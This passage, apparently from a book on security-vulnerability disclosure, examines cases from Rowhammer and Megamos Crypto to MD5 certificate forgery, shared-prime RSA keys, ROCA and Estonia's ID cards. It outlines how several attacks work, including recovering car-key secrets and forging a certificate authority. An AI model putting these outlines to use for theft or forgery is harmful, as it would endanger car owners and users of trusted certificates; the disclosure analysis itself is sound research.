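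The industry has since moved toward a more open approach. In 2024 JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, added per-row counting to DDR5, which lets a chip count how often programs use each row instead of watching a sample. The change cannot help modules already in use. Researchers are also still trying to reduce the overhead. *PVAC* (2026) proposes counting the disturbance to each potential victim row, and *MORDOR* (2026) proposes scheduling the protective refreshes more flexibly so that they take less time from ordinary work.

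### Disclosures since 2025

Researchers have kept finding new processor flaws. In May 2025 a group at ETH Zurich published Branch Privilege Injection, an attack that got past the barrier Intel had built into its processors to stop a program from training predictions for the kernel. If the processor switched from a program to the kernel before it had finished recording the program's predictions, it could store them as the kernel's. The group had told Intel in September 2024, and Intel released a microcode update that slowed one of its recent designs by up to 2.7 percent.

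In September 2025 the same group published VMScape, a Spectre attack in which a cloud customer's virtual machine could read secrets from the software that managed it. It affected AMD's Zen processors, including the newest generation, and some older Intel ones. The group had informed both companies three months earlier, and Linux developers released a mitigation that slowed systems by about 1 percent in typical use. Both cases support the prediction by Kocher and colleagues that makeshift countermeasures would not solve the problem. However, the mitigations slowed systems only slightly, and neither flaw became public before its embargo ended.

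Rowhammer also works on graphics cards. In July 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an Nvidia A6000 card, about six months after reporting it to Nvidia. The company advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. Error correction reduces the card's usable memory by about 6 percent and slows some machine-learning work by up to 10 percent, so customers who bought the card for its speed have a reason to leave it off.

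Unlike the companies in 2017, the Phoenix team involved a government body from the start. In June 2025 it reported its findings to Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, which passed them to SK Hynix, processor makers and large cloud companies. Nothing leaked before the agreed date in September. Modules already in use could not be repaired, but the team found that tripling the refresh rate stopped its attack, though this reduced performance by 8.4 percent on a standard set of benchmarks. AMD prepared a firmware update for personal computers. Owners whose computer maker does not offer a faster refresh rate have to replace the memory or accept the risk.

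## Megamos Crypto: the court order against a paper on car immobilizers

Memory manufacturers could keep their Rowhammer defenses secret only until researchers worked them out and published them. In June 2013 Volkswagen went further and persuaded the High Court in London to stop three researchers from publishing the cipher used in millions of car keys. Their paper came out two years later with one sentence removed.

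Megamos Crypto is a cipher used in immobilizers, anti-theft devices that stop an engine from starting unless the right key is present. The French company Thales created the cipher in the mid-1990s and licensed it to the Swiss firm EM Microelectronic, which built it into a chip (Communications of the ACM, 2013). The parts maker Delphi put the chip into complete immobilizers and sold them to Volkswagen and many other carmakers. At least 26 makes of vehicle used Megamos in some models, including Fiat, Honda, Ferrari and Porsche.

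### How the car and the key recognize each other

The chip sits in the plastic part of the key and has no battery. A coil in the dashboard, usually around the ignition lock, supplies its power and carries the messages. The button that unlocks the doors is a separate system. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, described what happens when the driver turns on the ignition:

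1. The car reads the chip's identification number.
2. The car picks a random number and runs the cipher on it, using a secret that it shares with the key. It sends the chip the random number and 28 bits of the result.
3. The chip does the same calculation with its own copy of the secret. If the 28 bits match, it replies with the next 20.
4. The car checks the 20 bits and lets the engine start. If they are wrong, it blocks the fuel injection and disables the spark plugs.

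The secret is 96 bits long and is never sent between the car and the key. Nobody could guess it by trying all 2⁹⁶ possibilities. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the secret does not leak. The makers of Megamos also kept the cipher's workings secret, and the researchers found that its security depended on this more than it should have.

### Three ways to copy a key

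The first attack works on every car that uses Megamos. The cipher's internal state, which changes at each step, is only 56 bits long, so it has far fewer possible values than the secret. An attacker records two successful exchanges between a car and its key. A computer then tries all 2⁵⁶ possible states near the end of the first exchange and keeps the ones that correctly produce the last 15 bits, about 2⁴¹ of them.

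Because the cipher can also run backward, the computer can trace each remaining state to the start of the exchange and work out which secrets could have led to it. This produces about 2⁴⁸ candidates. The second exchange contains 48 bits to check them against, so on average only the right one remains. Verdult and colleagues estimated that the search would take less than two days on COPACOBANA, a code-breaking machine with 120 programmable chips.

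The second attack exploits the way the key stores its secret. Many keys in use had unlocked memory, or a lock with a publicly known default PIN, so anyone within range could write to them. The chip accepts a new secret in six blocks of 16 bits. An attacker records one valid message from the car, then overwrites the first block with each possible value, replaying the message each time. The other 80 bits are still correct, so the chip answers only when the new value matches the original block. The attacker then repeats the process for the other five blocks. With 65,536 possible values per block, the attack takes fewer than 400,000 attempts. The replay works because the chip never sends the car a random number of its own.

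A refined version of this attack took 30 minutes. The researchers used it on several cars and started the engines with a device that imitated the key.

In doing so they found a third weakness. Many of the secrets they recovered began with 32 zeros, probably because carmakers wanted to stay compatible with older immobilizers. For one German car, an attacker would apparently need to guess only 24 bits of the secret. When the first 32 bits are always the same, an attacker can do most of the calculation once, in advance, for all such cars. The researchers proposed storing the results in a compressed 1.5-terabyte table, which COPACOBANA could build in under five days. With the table, a standard laptop could find a weak secret in a few minutes.

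| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cipher | Two recorded exchanges | Under two days on COPACOBANA (estimate) | A new cipher |
| On the stored secret | One recorded exchange and access to an unlocked key | 30 minutes (done on real cars) | Locking the key's memory |
| On weak secrets | Two recorded exchanges and a secret that starts with zeros | Minutes on a laptop, with the table (estimate) | Random secrets |

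All three attacks require the thief to get close to both the car and the key. A parking attendant or a rental customer has both for a while. Two thieves could also work together, with one at the car and the other about an inch from the owner's pocket.

### Why no update could reach the cars

Carmakers could prevent the second and third attacks by setting up new keys properly. Owners could lock their existing keys with the researchers' free software and a compatible radio reader, which few drivers own. The first attack depends on the cipher's design, and Verdult and colleagues thought only a complete redesign would stop it.

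A redesigned cipher would not have helped cars already on the road, because the old one is built into the chip in each key and the car has to use the same cipher. A carmaker would have had to give every owner new keys and fit every car with an immobilizer that worked with them. The Megamos cars went unpatched partly because nobody wanted to pay for the parts. Recalling them would have been expensive but possible. In the summer of 2015 Fiat recalled 1.4 million cars over other security flaws, according to Fortune (2015).

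For new cars, manufacturers could already buy chips that used AES, a public and thoroughly studied cipher. The researchers put the extra cost at a dollar or less and were surprised that makers of cars costing $50,000 or more had not switched.

### From the chip maker to the High Court

The research began when local police described occasional car thefts that nobody could explain. The police strongly suspected that the thieves were using "car diagnostic" devices, which can start a car without a genuine key.

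One such device was Tango Programmer, which the Bulgarian company Scorpio sold for about €1,000. Locksmiths and repair shops used it to make new keys, so its software had to perform the Megamos calculations. That software had been available online since 2009. Scorpio had protected it heavily against copying, but the researchers got past the protections and extracted the cipher.

The researchers told EM, the chip maker, about the flaw in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference in Washington. In the Netherlands, where two of the three worked, researchers considered six months' notice normal, according to a Guardian report quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *Volkswagen and other keyless ignitions easy to hack*. But EM was slow to react, and Volkswagen, whose customers' cars were at risk of theft, learned of the paper only on May 23, 2013,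 less than three months before the conference. The security company Bitdefender reports that the researchers told Volkswagen directly that month.

Volkswagen asked the researchers to leave out the codes and publish the rest. They declined, according to IT Pro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists from revealing luxury car security*. Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham in February, which allowed Volkswagen to sue in England. On June 25 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, an order meant to last until a full trial.

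### The judge's reasons

An English court is supposed to be very reluctant to restrain publication before a trial, so Birss first had to decide whether the companies would probably win at trial. They claimed breach of confidence, alleging that the researchers were about to publish a trade secret they should have known was improperly obtained. According to York University's case summary, *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, the secret most likely belonged to Thales, which the judge added to the case, but Volkswagen also had a legitimate interest in protecting it.

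Both sides accepted for the purposes of the hearing that English law lets people take apart a product they have bought and use what they learn. The researchers could probably have published if they had extracted the cipher from a Megamos chip. They could have done this by "chip slicing", in which a laboratory cuts the chip open and works out the cipher from the arrangement of its transistors. It would have cost around £50,000, according to a Guardian report quoted in Boing Boing's *At VW's request, English court censors Usenix Security presentation on keyless entry* (2013).

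The researchers had used Tango Programmer instead, and they thought Scorpio had probably sliced a chip. Birss found the origin of Scorpio's software murky, though he did not hold the company's Bulgarian address or the poor English on its website against it. He noted that Scorpio anticipated illegal use in its own disclaimers, and he faulted the researchers for making little effort to find out where the cipher had come from. He concluded that the companies would probably be able to show that the software was not legitimate.

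Volkswagen argued that the paper would help "a sophisticated criminal gang with the right tools" to steal cars. Birss said he would not have stopped publication merely to spare the company embarrassment. He recognized the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He also held the researchers' refusal to redact the paper against them. He thought they could have shown other academics what they had achieved without printing the cipher, and that they used the term "responsible disclosure" to justify what they had already decided to do.

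### What the order kept secret, and from whom

The researchers' main reply was that criminals could buy the same software. They argued that without publication the "industry and criminals know security is weak but the public do not". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, made much the same point when the press reported the story in late July.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it sounds. Tango Programmer contained the cipher, but neither it nor similar tools could recover a key's secret. A criminal with such a tool would still have had to find the weaknesses, which the paper explained step by step. The judge was right that publication would save attackers some difficult work.

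However, thieves with such a tool had little need of that work. Devices like Tango Programmer could read the memory of a car's computer and register a blank key as genuine without the original key. Thieves needed access to the car's internal wiring to do this, but not to the owner's key, which the paper's attacks required. Researchers had also shown in 2011 that fairly standard equipment could relay signals between a keyless car and a distant key, without breaking the cipher.

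The second half of the argument, about owners, is stronger. The paper listed affected models and explained how to lock a key's memory, and neither was a trade secret. The order blocked only key sections, so the authors could have published the rest in 2013, but they withdrew the whole paper. Owners went without this advice for two years partly because of the lawsuit and partly because the authors would not accept the cuts.

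In an analysis quoted in Communications of the ACM, the lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson criticized the court for misunderstanding "responsible disclosure". Researchers use the term for coordinated disclosure with a publication date fixed in advance. The judge had treated it as a promise to warn the manufacturer and then respect its wishes. Carolina and Paterson were right about the term, but a deadline could only have pushed Volkswagen to stop putting the chip into new cars, because those already on the road could not be repaired that way.

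Schneier (2013), in *Scientists Banned from Revealing Details of Car-Security Hack*, called the ruling bad news for researchers and objected to suppressing science to protect a corporation's reputation. This objection misses the judge's main point, because he had ruled out reputation as a reason. Carolina and Paterson worried that the mere prospect of a lawsuit would deter people from doing such research or from working with colleagues in Britain.

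The effect of this one order is hard to measure. *Above the Parapets*, a post on disclose.io's blog, describes a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas of how legal risk has affected security researchers, and calls it the first qualitative study of their experiences. The study supports the general claim that legal threats discourage good-faith work, but it concerns anti-hacking laws, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act, whereas Volkswagen sued over confidential information.

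### The Dutch court and the Mifare Classic

Five years earlier, a Dutch court had allowed the same research group to publish. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, where Verdult and Ege worked, reported serious flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip in contactless cards. Passengers used these cards to pay for public transport in the Netherlands and London, and Amsterdam's airport used them to control access. NXP, which made the chip, sued to stop the researchers from publishing their paper.

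The Dutch judge ruled that freedom of expression covered the paper and that a democratic society has a great interest in the publication of scientific results. The judge also found that the researchers had acted carefully in informing NXP. Communications of the ACM doubted that Volkswagen could have won in the Netherlands or elsewhere in continental Europe.

In both cases a company had relied on a secret cipher in a chip it could not update, and academics had warned the chip maker before publishing. Stolen cars may be a more direct harm than free train rides, but the security of a card that opens airport doors is also important. The judges' different views of the researchers' conduct mattered more than the difference in harm. The Dutch judge thought the group had been careful, while Birss thought they had been careless about their source and stubborn about redaction. The English ruling was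 also preliminary and made within weeks, and a trial might have brought out more evidence about where Scorpio's software came from.

### One sentence removed

Despite the order, the researchers could still prove that they had done the work first. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) posted a short notice with the paper's title, the date of the injunction and a cryptographic hash of the final text. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from it, but changing a single letter produces a different string. The researchers could therefore show anyone the original later and prove that it existed in 2013. The version they eventually published cannot serve as that proof because its text is different.

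Verdult still spoke at the conference in August 2013. He covered the background and the alternatives to Megamos but left out the technical core, according to the conference page for Verdult, Garcia and Ege's talk, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*. After two years of negotiation with Volkswagen, the researchers agreed to remove one sentence and presented the paper on August 12, 2015. Tatarevic (2015) reports in *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* that the removed sentence described one component of the chip's calculations.

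The paper defines every part of the cipher except the output filter, the function that turns 20 bits of the internal state into one bit of output. The text says only that this function was "deliberately omitted", although the abstract still says the paper describes the cipher "in full detail". Without the filter, a reader can follow every weakness but cannot calculate what the car and the key send each other, so the published text is not enough to build a working attack.

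This was a much smaller cut than Volkswagen had wanted in 2013, when it objected to publishing the cipher at all. It was also a sensible one, since other researchers could still check nearly all of the reasoning, and owners still got the list of cars and the advice. Anyone able to extract the cipher from Tango Programmer, as the researchers had, could supply the missing function, but that takes far more skill than copying it from a paper. The researchers also did not release their attack software. If both sides had accepted a cut like this in the summer of 2013, owners could have had the paper two years earlier at little extra risk.

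When no patch is coming, an agreed redaction has an advantage over an embargo, because the redacted sentence can stay unpublished until the affected cars are scrapped. But this helps only if manufacturers stop building cars with the same vulnerability.

### Thefts, and what the carmakers changed

The police suspicions show that thieves were defeating immobilizers before the researchers wrote anything, but the thieves could have registered a new key with a diagnostic device instead of breaking Megamos.

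Figures from the time of the injunction are no more specific. According to the technology magazine CIO, London's Metropolitan Police said that thieves had stolen more than 6,000 cars and vans in a year without the owners' keys, 42 percent of all car and van thefts. News reports often quoted this figure alongside the Megamos paper. It shows that keyless theft was common while the paper was under court order, but it covers every make of car and every method of keyless theft, so it does not show what part Megamos played. The order could not have prevented thefts that used tools already on the market.

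There is also no good evidence of thefts that used the paper after 2015. Verdult and Garcia (2015) mentioned none in *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, an article published that December. As with checkm8, the lack of reports proves little, since a copied key leaves no broken lock and the police might not be able to tell it from a registered blank. Both the prediction of an "epidemic" of car crime, which the order was meant to prevent, and the claim that publication was harmless remain guesses.

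The researchers understood that the chip maker had acted on part of the warning by taking measures against the attacks on weak secrets and unlocked keys. These were the easiest attacks, so the change was worthwhile for new keys, but it did not fix the cipher. Verdult and Garcia tested a 2014 Seat Ibiza, made by a Volkswagen subsidiary, so at least one model apparently still had a Megamos chip more than a year after EM received the warning. The injunction gave Volkswagen time to change chips but did not require it to do so.

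Volkswagen handled its next dispute with Garcia without going to court. In November 2015 he and other researchers told the company about flaws in the remote controls that lock and unlock its cars, and they met Volkswagen and one of its suppliers in February 2016. Insurance Journal's *VW's Keyless Entry Systems Vulnerable to Hacking* (2016) reports that Volkswagen acknowledged the flaws and described the exchange as constructive. The researchers agreed to leave out details that would have helped thieves break into cars, and they published that August, nine months after giving notice.

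## Weak keys and certificates: publishing the finding, withholding the method

Volkswagen went to court before it got one sentence removed from the Megamos paper. Researchers who find flaws in the keys and certificates behind websites, software updates and identity cards have more often decided for themselves what to leave out. Several immediately gave owners a way to check for the flaw, but waited weeks or months to explain how to exploit it.

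### Keys, certificates and hashes

In public-key cryptography, each user has a private key and a public key. The user keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign documents or read encrypted messages. Anyone can use the public key to check the user's signatures or encrypt a message that only the user can read. In RSA, for many years the most common such system on the internet, the public key contains a large number, N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can work out the primes can calculate the private key. If the primes are random and N is 2,048 bits long, no existing computer can find them in a useful time.

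A certificate links a public key to a name, such as a website's address. Companies called certificate authorities (CAs) sign certificates, and every browser comes with a list of CAs whose signatures it accepts. To sign a certificate, a CA applies a hash function to it, as the Megamos researchers did to their paper, and signs only the resulting hash. The signature is therefore equally valid for any other certificate with the same hash.

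When a program turns out to make weak keys, its maker can fix the program, but the keys already in use remain weak, and each owner has to replace their own. Some owners can't make a good replacement on the same device because the faulty program is in a smart card's read-only memory. Others don't know they have a key because it is inside a router or printer.

### The forged certificate authority, 2008

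A collision is two different inputs with the same hash, and a good hash function makes collisions practically impossible to find. MD5, which dates from 1991, lost that property in 2004, when Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented a collision. The first MD5 collisions were of little use to a forger, because the two inputs had to begin with the same text. In 2007 Marc Stevens removed that limit with a method that starts with any two texts and calculates random-looking data to add to each so that their hashes match.

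Cryptographers took this as a firm warning to stop signing certificates with MD5. In July 2008 Stevens and six colleagues began looking for CAs that still did. They collected about 30,000 certificates from CAs that Firefox trusted (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008, *MD5 considered harmful today*). About 9,000 used MD5, and RapidSSL had issued 97 percent of those.

The team planned to create two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was for an ordinary website, and RapidSSL would sign it without suspicion. The other declared its holder to be a CA. Once RapidSSL had signed the ordinary certificate, the team could copy the signature onto the forged one. They hid the random-looking data that made the hashes match in the website's public key, which looks random anyway, and in a comment field of the forged certificate that browsers ignore.

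The calculation took up to three days and depended on the exact text of the ordinary certificate, including the serial number and time of issue that RapidSSL would fill in. Both were predictable because RapidSSL's automated system issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer's final click and numbered its certificates in order. On a Thursday night the team would buy a certificate to see the current number, choose a number that the system should reach by Sunday night, and start the calculation on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. On Sunday they would buy more certificates to bring the count up to the chosen number. Other customers' orders and one-second delays spoiled the first three attempts, but the fourth succeeded. The team spent $657 on certificates.

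The team could now issue a certificate for any website, including sites that had never used MD5, and every common browser would accept it. Revoking the forged certificate would have been difficult, because browsers found the revocation server from an address in the certificate, and this one had no room for an address. The team therefore dated it August 2004, so that a browser on a computer with the right date would reject it as expired, even if someone stole its private key. Anyone who wanted to check the claim could set their computer's clock back.

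Sotirov and colleagues presented the work in Berlin on December 30, 2008. They had contacted the browser makers, but in their account they do not mention giving the CAs advance notice. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates as soon as the work became public and offered customers free replacements.

The team held back the improvements that had made the calculation fast enough. They estimated that without these improvements, experienced cryptographers would need at least a month to repeat the work. They published the method on March 11, 2009, in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and the Creation of a Rogue CA* (Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, 2009). They released the code on June 16, almost half a year after the major CAs had abandoned MD5.

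A delay of a few months was enough because so few people had to act. Nobody could repair MD5, but six CAs had been using it and each could switch to another hash function. Website owners did not have to do anything, since certificates issued to honest customers were still sound. The delay could not help against a forged certificate that already existed, which Sotirov and colleagues thought unlikely but could not rule out.

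### Flame, and a collision in SHA-1

In May 2012 security researchers reported Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It could spread through a local network by posing as a Windows update. Windows accepted the fake update because Flame's makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. An old Microsoft licensing service had kept signing certificates with MD5 after the commercial CAs stopped.

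Stevens examined the forged certificate and found that its makers had developed their own variant of the attack instead of using his published method. This would have required expert cryptographers. The certificate apparently dated from early 2010, when Stevens's code had been public for months, so the makers could have used it but evidently did not need it.

Withholding the method for longer would not have stopped a group as skilled as the one behind Flame. But Flame is poor evidence about less skilled attackers, whom the delay was most likely to slow down. It is better evidence of the limits of publicity. The 2008 team found the CAs that used MD5 by collecting certificates from public websites, which could not have revealed an internal licensing service. Microsoft had to look for that service itself, and had more than three years after the Berlin talk to do so.

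The 2008 team had also warned against SHA-1, a common replacement for MD5. In February 2017 Stevens and colleagues at the Dutch research institute CWI and at Google published the first SHA-1 collision, a pair of PDF files with different contents and the same hash. Finding it took about nine quintillion SHA-1 calculations. The team immediately released a test that Stevens had developed from his earlier work on MD5 to recognize files made with this kind of attack, and announced that it would wait 90 days before releasing code for making more such PDFs. But anyone could add the same data to the end of both published files and their hashes would still match. Within days other people had used this to write tools that made new colliding PDFs. The forged certificate of 2008 had been safer to publish because its expired date made it useless to anyone else.

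### Two keys with a prime in common, 2012

RSA keys can be weak even when the mathematics and the program are sound. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues traced weak keys to a lack of randomness. They scanned the internet and found 29 million hosts that accepted connections on the port for encrypted web pages, and 23 million on the port for SSH, a system for logging in to computers remotely. They collected the hosts' public keys and looked for pairs that shared one prime.

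A small example shows why such a pair is weak. Suppose two devices have the public numbers 8,633 and 8,989. To factor either number alone, an attacker would have to try one prime after another, which is easy here but hopeless with numbers hundreds of digits long. Finding the largest number that divides both of them is easy at any size, with a method that Euclid described:

1. Dividing 8,989 by 8,633 leaves a remainder of 356.
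2. Dividing 8,633 by 356 leaves 89.
3. Dividing 356 by 89 leaves nothing, so 89 is the greatest common divisor.

Dividing the public numbers by 89 gives the other two primes, 97 and 101, and the attacker can calculate both private keys. With real keys this takes a laptop less than a second.

Checking 11 million keys in pairs would take more than 60 trillion comparisons. Heninger and colleagues avoided this by multiplying all the keys together and comparing each key with the product of the others. The calculation took 1.6 hours on a rented computer and gave them the private keys of 64,081 web hosts, about 0.5 percent of the total.

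Nearly all of these were devices such as routers, firewalls and printers. Many generated their keys when first switched on, before they had gathered any unpredictable data from their surroundings. Two devices of the same model could then generate the same first prime. If the clock ticked or a network packet arrived before they generated the second, their second primes differed and their keys looked unrelated.

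Heninger and colleagues could not usefully withhold their method, because Euclid had already described it. A group led by Arjen Lenstra, who had also worked on the MD5 forgery, announced the same discovery in the same month. Heninger's team instead withheld the list of broken keys and set up a website where owners could check their own. According to UC San Diego's Jacobs School of Engineering, Heninger thought the only fix was for manufacturers and software developers to generate keys with good randomness.

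*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, 2016) reports that the 2012 team notified 61 vendors between February and June of that year. The team could find a security contact for only 13 and wrote to likely addresses at the others. Of the 37 vendors whose products had weak RSA keys, about half acknowledged the message and five issued a public advisory. Many of the devices ran Linux, whose developers corrected its random number generator in July 2012.

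Hastings and colleagues then looked at six years of internet scans and broke 313,330 of the 81 million different RSA keys they contained. The number of vulnerable hosts had gone up since 2012. Many vendors seemed never to have produced a patch, some were still shipping vulnerable products years after acknowledging the problem, and hardly any owners had patched their devices. Customers were generally no better protected if their vendor had answered the team or published an advisory.

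The largest single drop in the number of weak keys came in April 2014, after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. The drop had little to do with the 2012 warning. Many of the devices with weak keys seem to have gone offline, and scans for Heartbleed reportedly caused at least one family of devices to stop responding.

In 2012 the immediate danger was modest. Most of the weak keys protected the administration pages of small devices, and an attacker also had to see or redirect the traffic. By April 2016, however, 74 percent of the 61,240 vulnerable devices supported only an older way of setting up a connection, so someone who recorded the traffic could later decrypt it, including any administrator's password it contained.

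A later study by the certificate company Keyfactor, *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*, found that among 75 million certificates from the internet, 1 in 172 had a key that shared a prime factor with another key. A larger collection of keys contains more matches, so this rate does not necessarily mean that devices had become worse. In a sample of 100 million certificates from public logs, which mostly record certificates from recognized CAs, the same method broke only five.

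The lookup site was useful to a server administrator who had heard of the problem, but much less useful to the owner of a router, who would have needed to know that the router had a key, extract it and submit it. The 2012 team also never published a complete list of the affected vendors. That made attackers' work slightly harder, but it also kept owners from looking up the brand name on the box, the one clue they could easily have used.

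### ROCA: keys that anyone can recognize

The German company Infineon makes chips for identity cards, passports, security tokens and laptops. In 2016 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic noticed statistical oddities in RSA keys from its smart cards. They could not read the chip's software, but by early 2017 they had worked out from the keys alone how it chose primes. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, describes this work and the resulting attack, which became known as ROCA.

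A program normally tries random numbers until it finds a prime, which is slow on a smart card. Infineon's library apparently saved time by building every prime from a formula:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a fixed number, the product of at least the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × ...). "Mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a are random. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k and a together supply only 99 random bits.

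Because both primes have this form, the public number N also leaves a power of 65,537 when divided by M, which makes the keys easy to recognize. M is a multiple of 11, for example, and a power of 65,537 divided by 11 always leaves 1 or 10. Divided by 37, it always leaves 1, 10 or 26. An ordinary key can leave any remainder except zero, so it would pass the check for 11 one time in 5, the check for 37 one time in 12, and both one time in 60. With all of the primes in M, an ordinary 512-bit key has a 1 in 2¹⁵⁴ chance of looking like one of Infineon's. Nemec and colleagues tried the test on three million of the library's keys and a million others, and it classified them all without error.

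Breaking a key takes more work. Don Coppersmith had shown in the 1990s that anyone who knows half the bits of one prime can calculate the rest. For these keys, a correct guess at *a* supplies the known part, and Coppersmith's method finds *k*. A 2,048-bit key would need about 2²⁵⁵ guesses, far too many to try. But *M* is much larger than the method requires, so the team replaced it with a smaller product of some of the same primes. Huge numbers of values of *a* then gave the same remainder and could be tested with a single guess. That left about 21 billion guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

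| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented Amazon computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | Impractical |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | Impractical |

An attacker would need, on average, half the time and money in the table, and could divide the work among many machines. Ten thousand cores would finish the longest search for a 2,048-bit key in about five days. The times for keys of 2,048 bits or longer are estimates. The team did break 24 keys of 2,048 bits, but it had picked the 24 that needed the fewest guesses from a set of 137,000.

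The library's 4,096-bit keys were easier to break than its 3,072-bit keys, though breaking them was still far from practical. The library used the same M for 3,072-bit keys as for 2,048-bit ones, so the longer primes had far more random bits in k. For 4,096-bit keys it used a larger M, which made them weaker. An owner who followed the usual advice to choose the longest key available would have got a weaker key than one who chose 3,072 bits.

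### The test, then the method

The researchers reported the flaw to Infineon at the start of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing it. On October 16 they announced the flaw and released free tools that checked a public key for it. *Public disclosure*, the announcement from their laboratory, CRoCS, gave the costs of an attack and the affected key lengths but left the factoring method for a conference two weeks later. By then Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had issued updates or instructions. The paper appeared on October 30 without the factoring code, which Nemec and colleagues expected honest readers to be able to write themselves.

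The order of release made sense because the test was free and owners could run it without having the card or chip at hand. A company could check all its public keys in an afternoon. CRoCS acknowledged that attackers could also use the test to pick out the keys worth the expense of breaking. But the test helped owners more, because they could replace a weak key the day they found it, while attackers still had to work out how to break it.

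According to *ROCA* (2017), an article about the flaw, the cryptographers Bernstein and Lange rebuilt the attack before the original paper came out, in about a week of part-time work. SecurityWeek reports that their version was 5 to 25 percent faster than the original attack on 2,048-bit keys. Their *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017) treats the case as a study of how quickly someone can develop an attack from a limited disclosure.

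A test for weak keys has to describe what is unusual about them, which is a large clue to how to break them. The first version of the tool checked only remainders, and the team switched it to checking the full structure once the paper was out. But the permitted remainders are the powers of 65,537, a number every cryptographer knows from RSA, so the first version did not hide the formula well.

The laboratory had also published its statistics on Infineon's keys in August 2016, before it understood what they meant. Bernstein and Lange thought that attackers could have worked out the whole attack from that paper, and guessed that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier, but offered no evidence that anyone had. If they were right, the final two weeks of secrecy protected owners only from people who could not work out the attack themselves. The preceding eight months were more useful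 because they gave vendors time to prepare updates.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia had the most to lose of any country known to be affected. Its citizens used their identity cards to sign contracts, bank, collect prescriptions and vote online, and close to 5,000 services accepted the cards. Nemec and colleagues could measure the problem there because citizens' keys were listed in a public directory. They found weak keys for 55 percent of a sample of about 130,000 citizens, and for all 4,414 "e-residents" (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity) they checked.

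Infineon had known about the flaw since February, but Estonia did not learn of it until late summer, more than six months into the embargo. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), a review by the country's Information System Authority (RIA), says that the expected warnings from vendors and international bodies failed and that the researchers supplied the information instead. As with Megamos, telling the chip maker did not reliably inform those who had to deal with the consequences.

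The government told the public in early September, about six weeks before the researchers' announcement. The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017) reports that the government called the risk theoretical and closed the directory of public keys. Closing the directory was sensible, since an attack needs the public key. But a digitally signed document normally includes the signer's public key, so anyone who had received a digitally signed contract from a cardholder already had the key.

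At first the government left the cards in use. Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates of 760,000 ID* (2017) reports that on November 2, three days after the full paper appeared, Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said he knew of no identity theft but that the threat had become real. The next day the authorities suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reports that Ratas blamed the attention the flaw had attracted once it was known to affect cards and computers worldwide. Publication therefore did some harm, because it forced Estonia to cut off cardholders before most of them had renewed.

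The risk to any one person was much greater than the risk to the country. Breaking all 760,000 keys would have cost about $15 billion, at an average of $20,000 each. Bernstein and Lange suggested that graphics cards might reduce the average to $2,000 in electricity, but the total would still be $1.5 billion. An attacker who wanted to sign away one wealthy person's company, however, could afford even $20,000.

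Estonia repaired most of the damage without collecting the cards. The faulty library on the chip could not be changed, but the card also contained software for elliptic-curve cryptography, in which CRoCS had found no flaw. The authorities wrote an update that moved the owner's keys to that system, which people with a card reader could install at home. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that about 330,000 cards had been updated a month after the suspension. Cards that were never updated remained valid as physical identity documents, according to SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760,000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability*.

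Both the Estonian authorities and the owners of the routers in the 2012 study could find weak keys by testing the public half of each key pair. Estonia also had a register of its cardholders and a spare algorithm on every card. It could suspend certificates, which gave people a strong reason to renew. Nobody could switch off other people's routers, and few of the vendors told their customers to check for weak keys. RIA estimated that ROCA affected at least a billion chips worldwide. It also reported that other countries had to revoke the affected certificates because they had no way to suspend them while cardholders updated.

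## GSM encryption and SS7: flaws in telephone standards nobody owns alone

Estonia could repair most of its identity cards because one authority had issued them all and could suspend any that their owners didn't update. The mobile telephone system has no such authority. More than a thousand operators connect their networks, and each must follow the common standards so that its customers can call those of other operators. Researchers have known for decades that the cipher protecting GSM calls over the air is weak, and they have known since 2008 that outsiders can abuse the SS7 messages operators send each other.

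### A5/1, the cipher of 2G phones

GSM, the second generation of mobile telephony (2G), encrypts a call only between the phone and the nearest mast. The main cipher, A5/1, dates from 1987, and manufacturers at first had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see it. The general design leaked in 1994. Marc Briceno worked out the full design from a phone in 1999, according to *Eavesdropping on GSM* (van den Broek, 2011).

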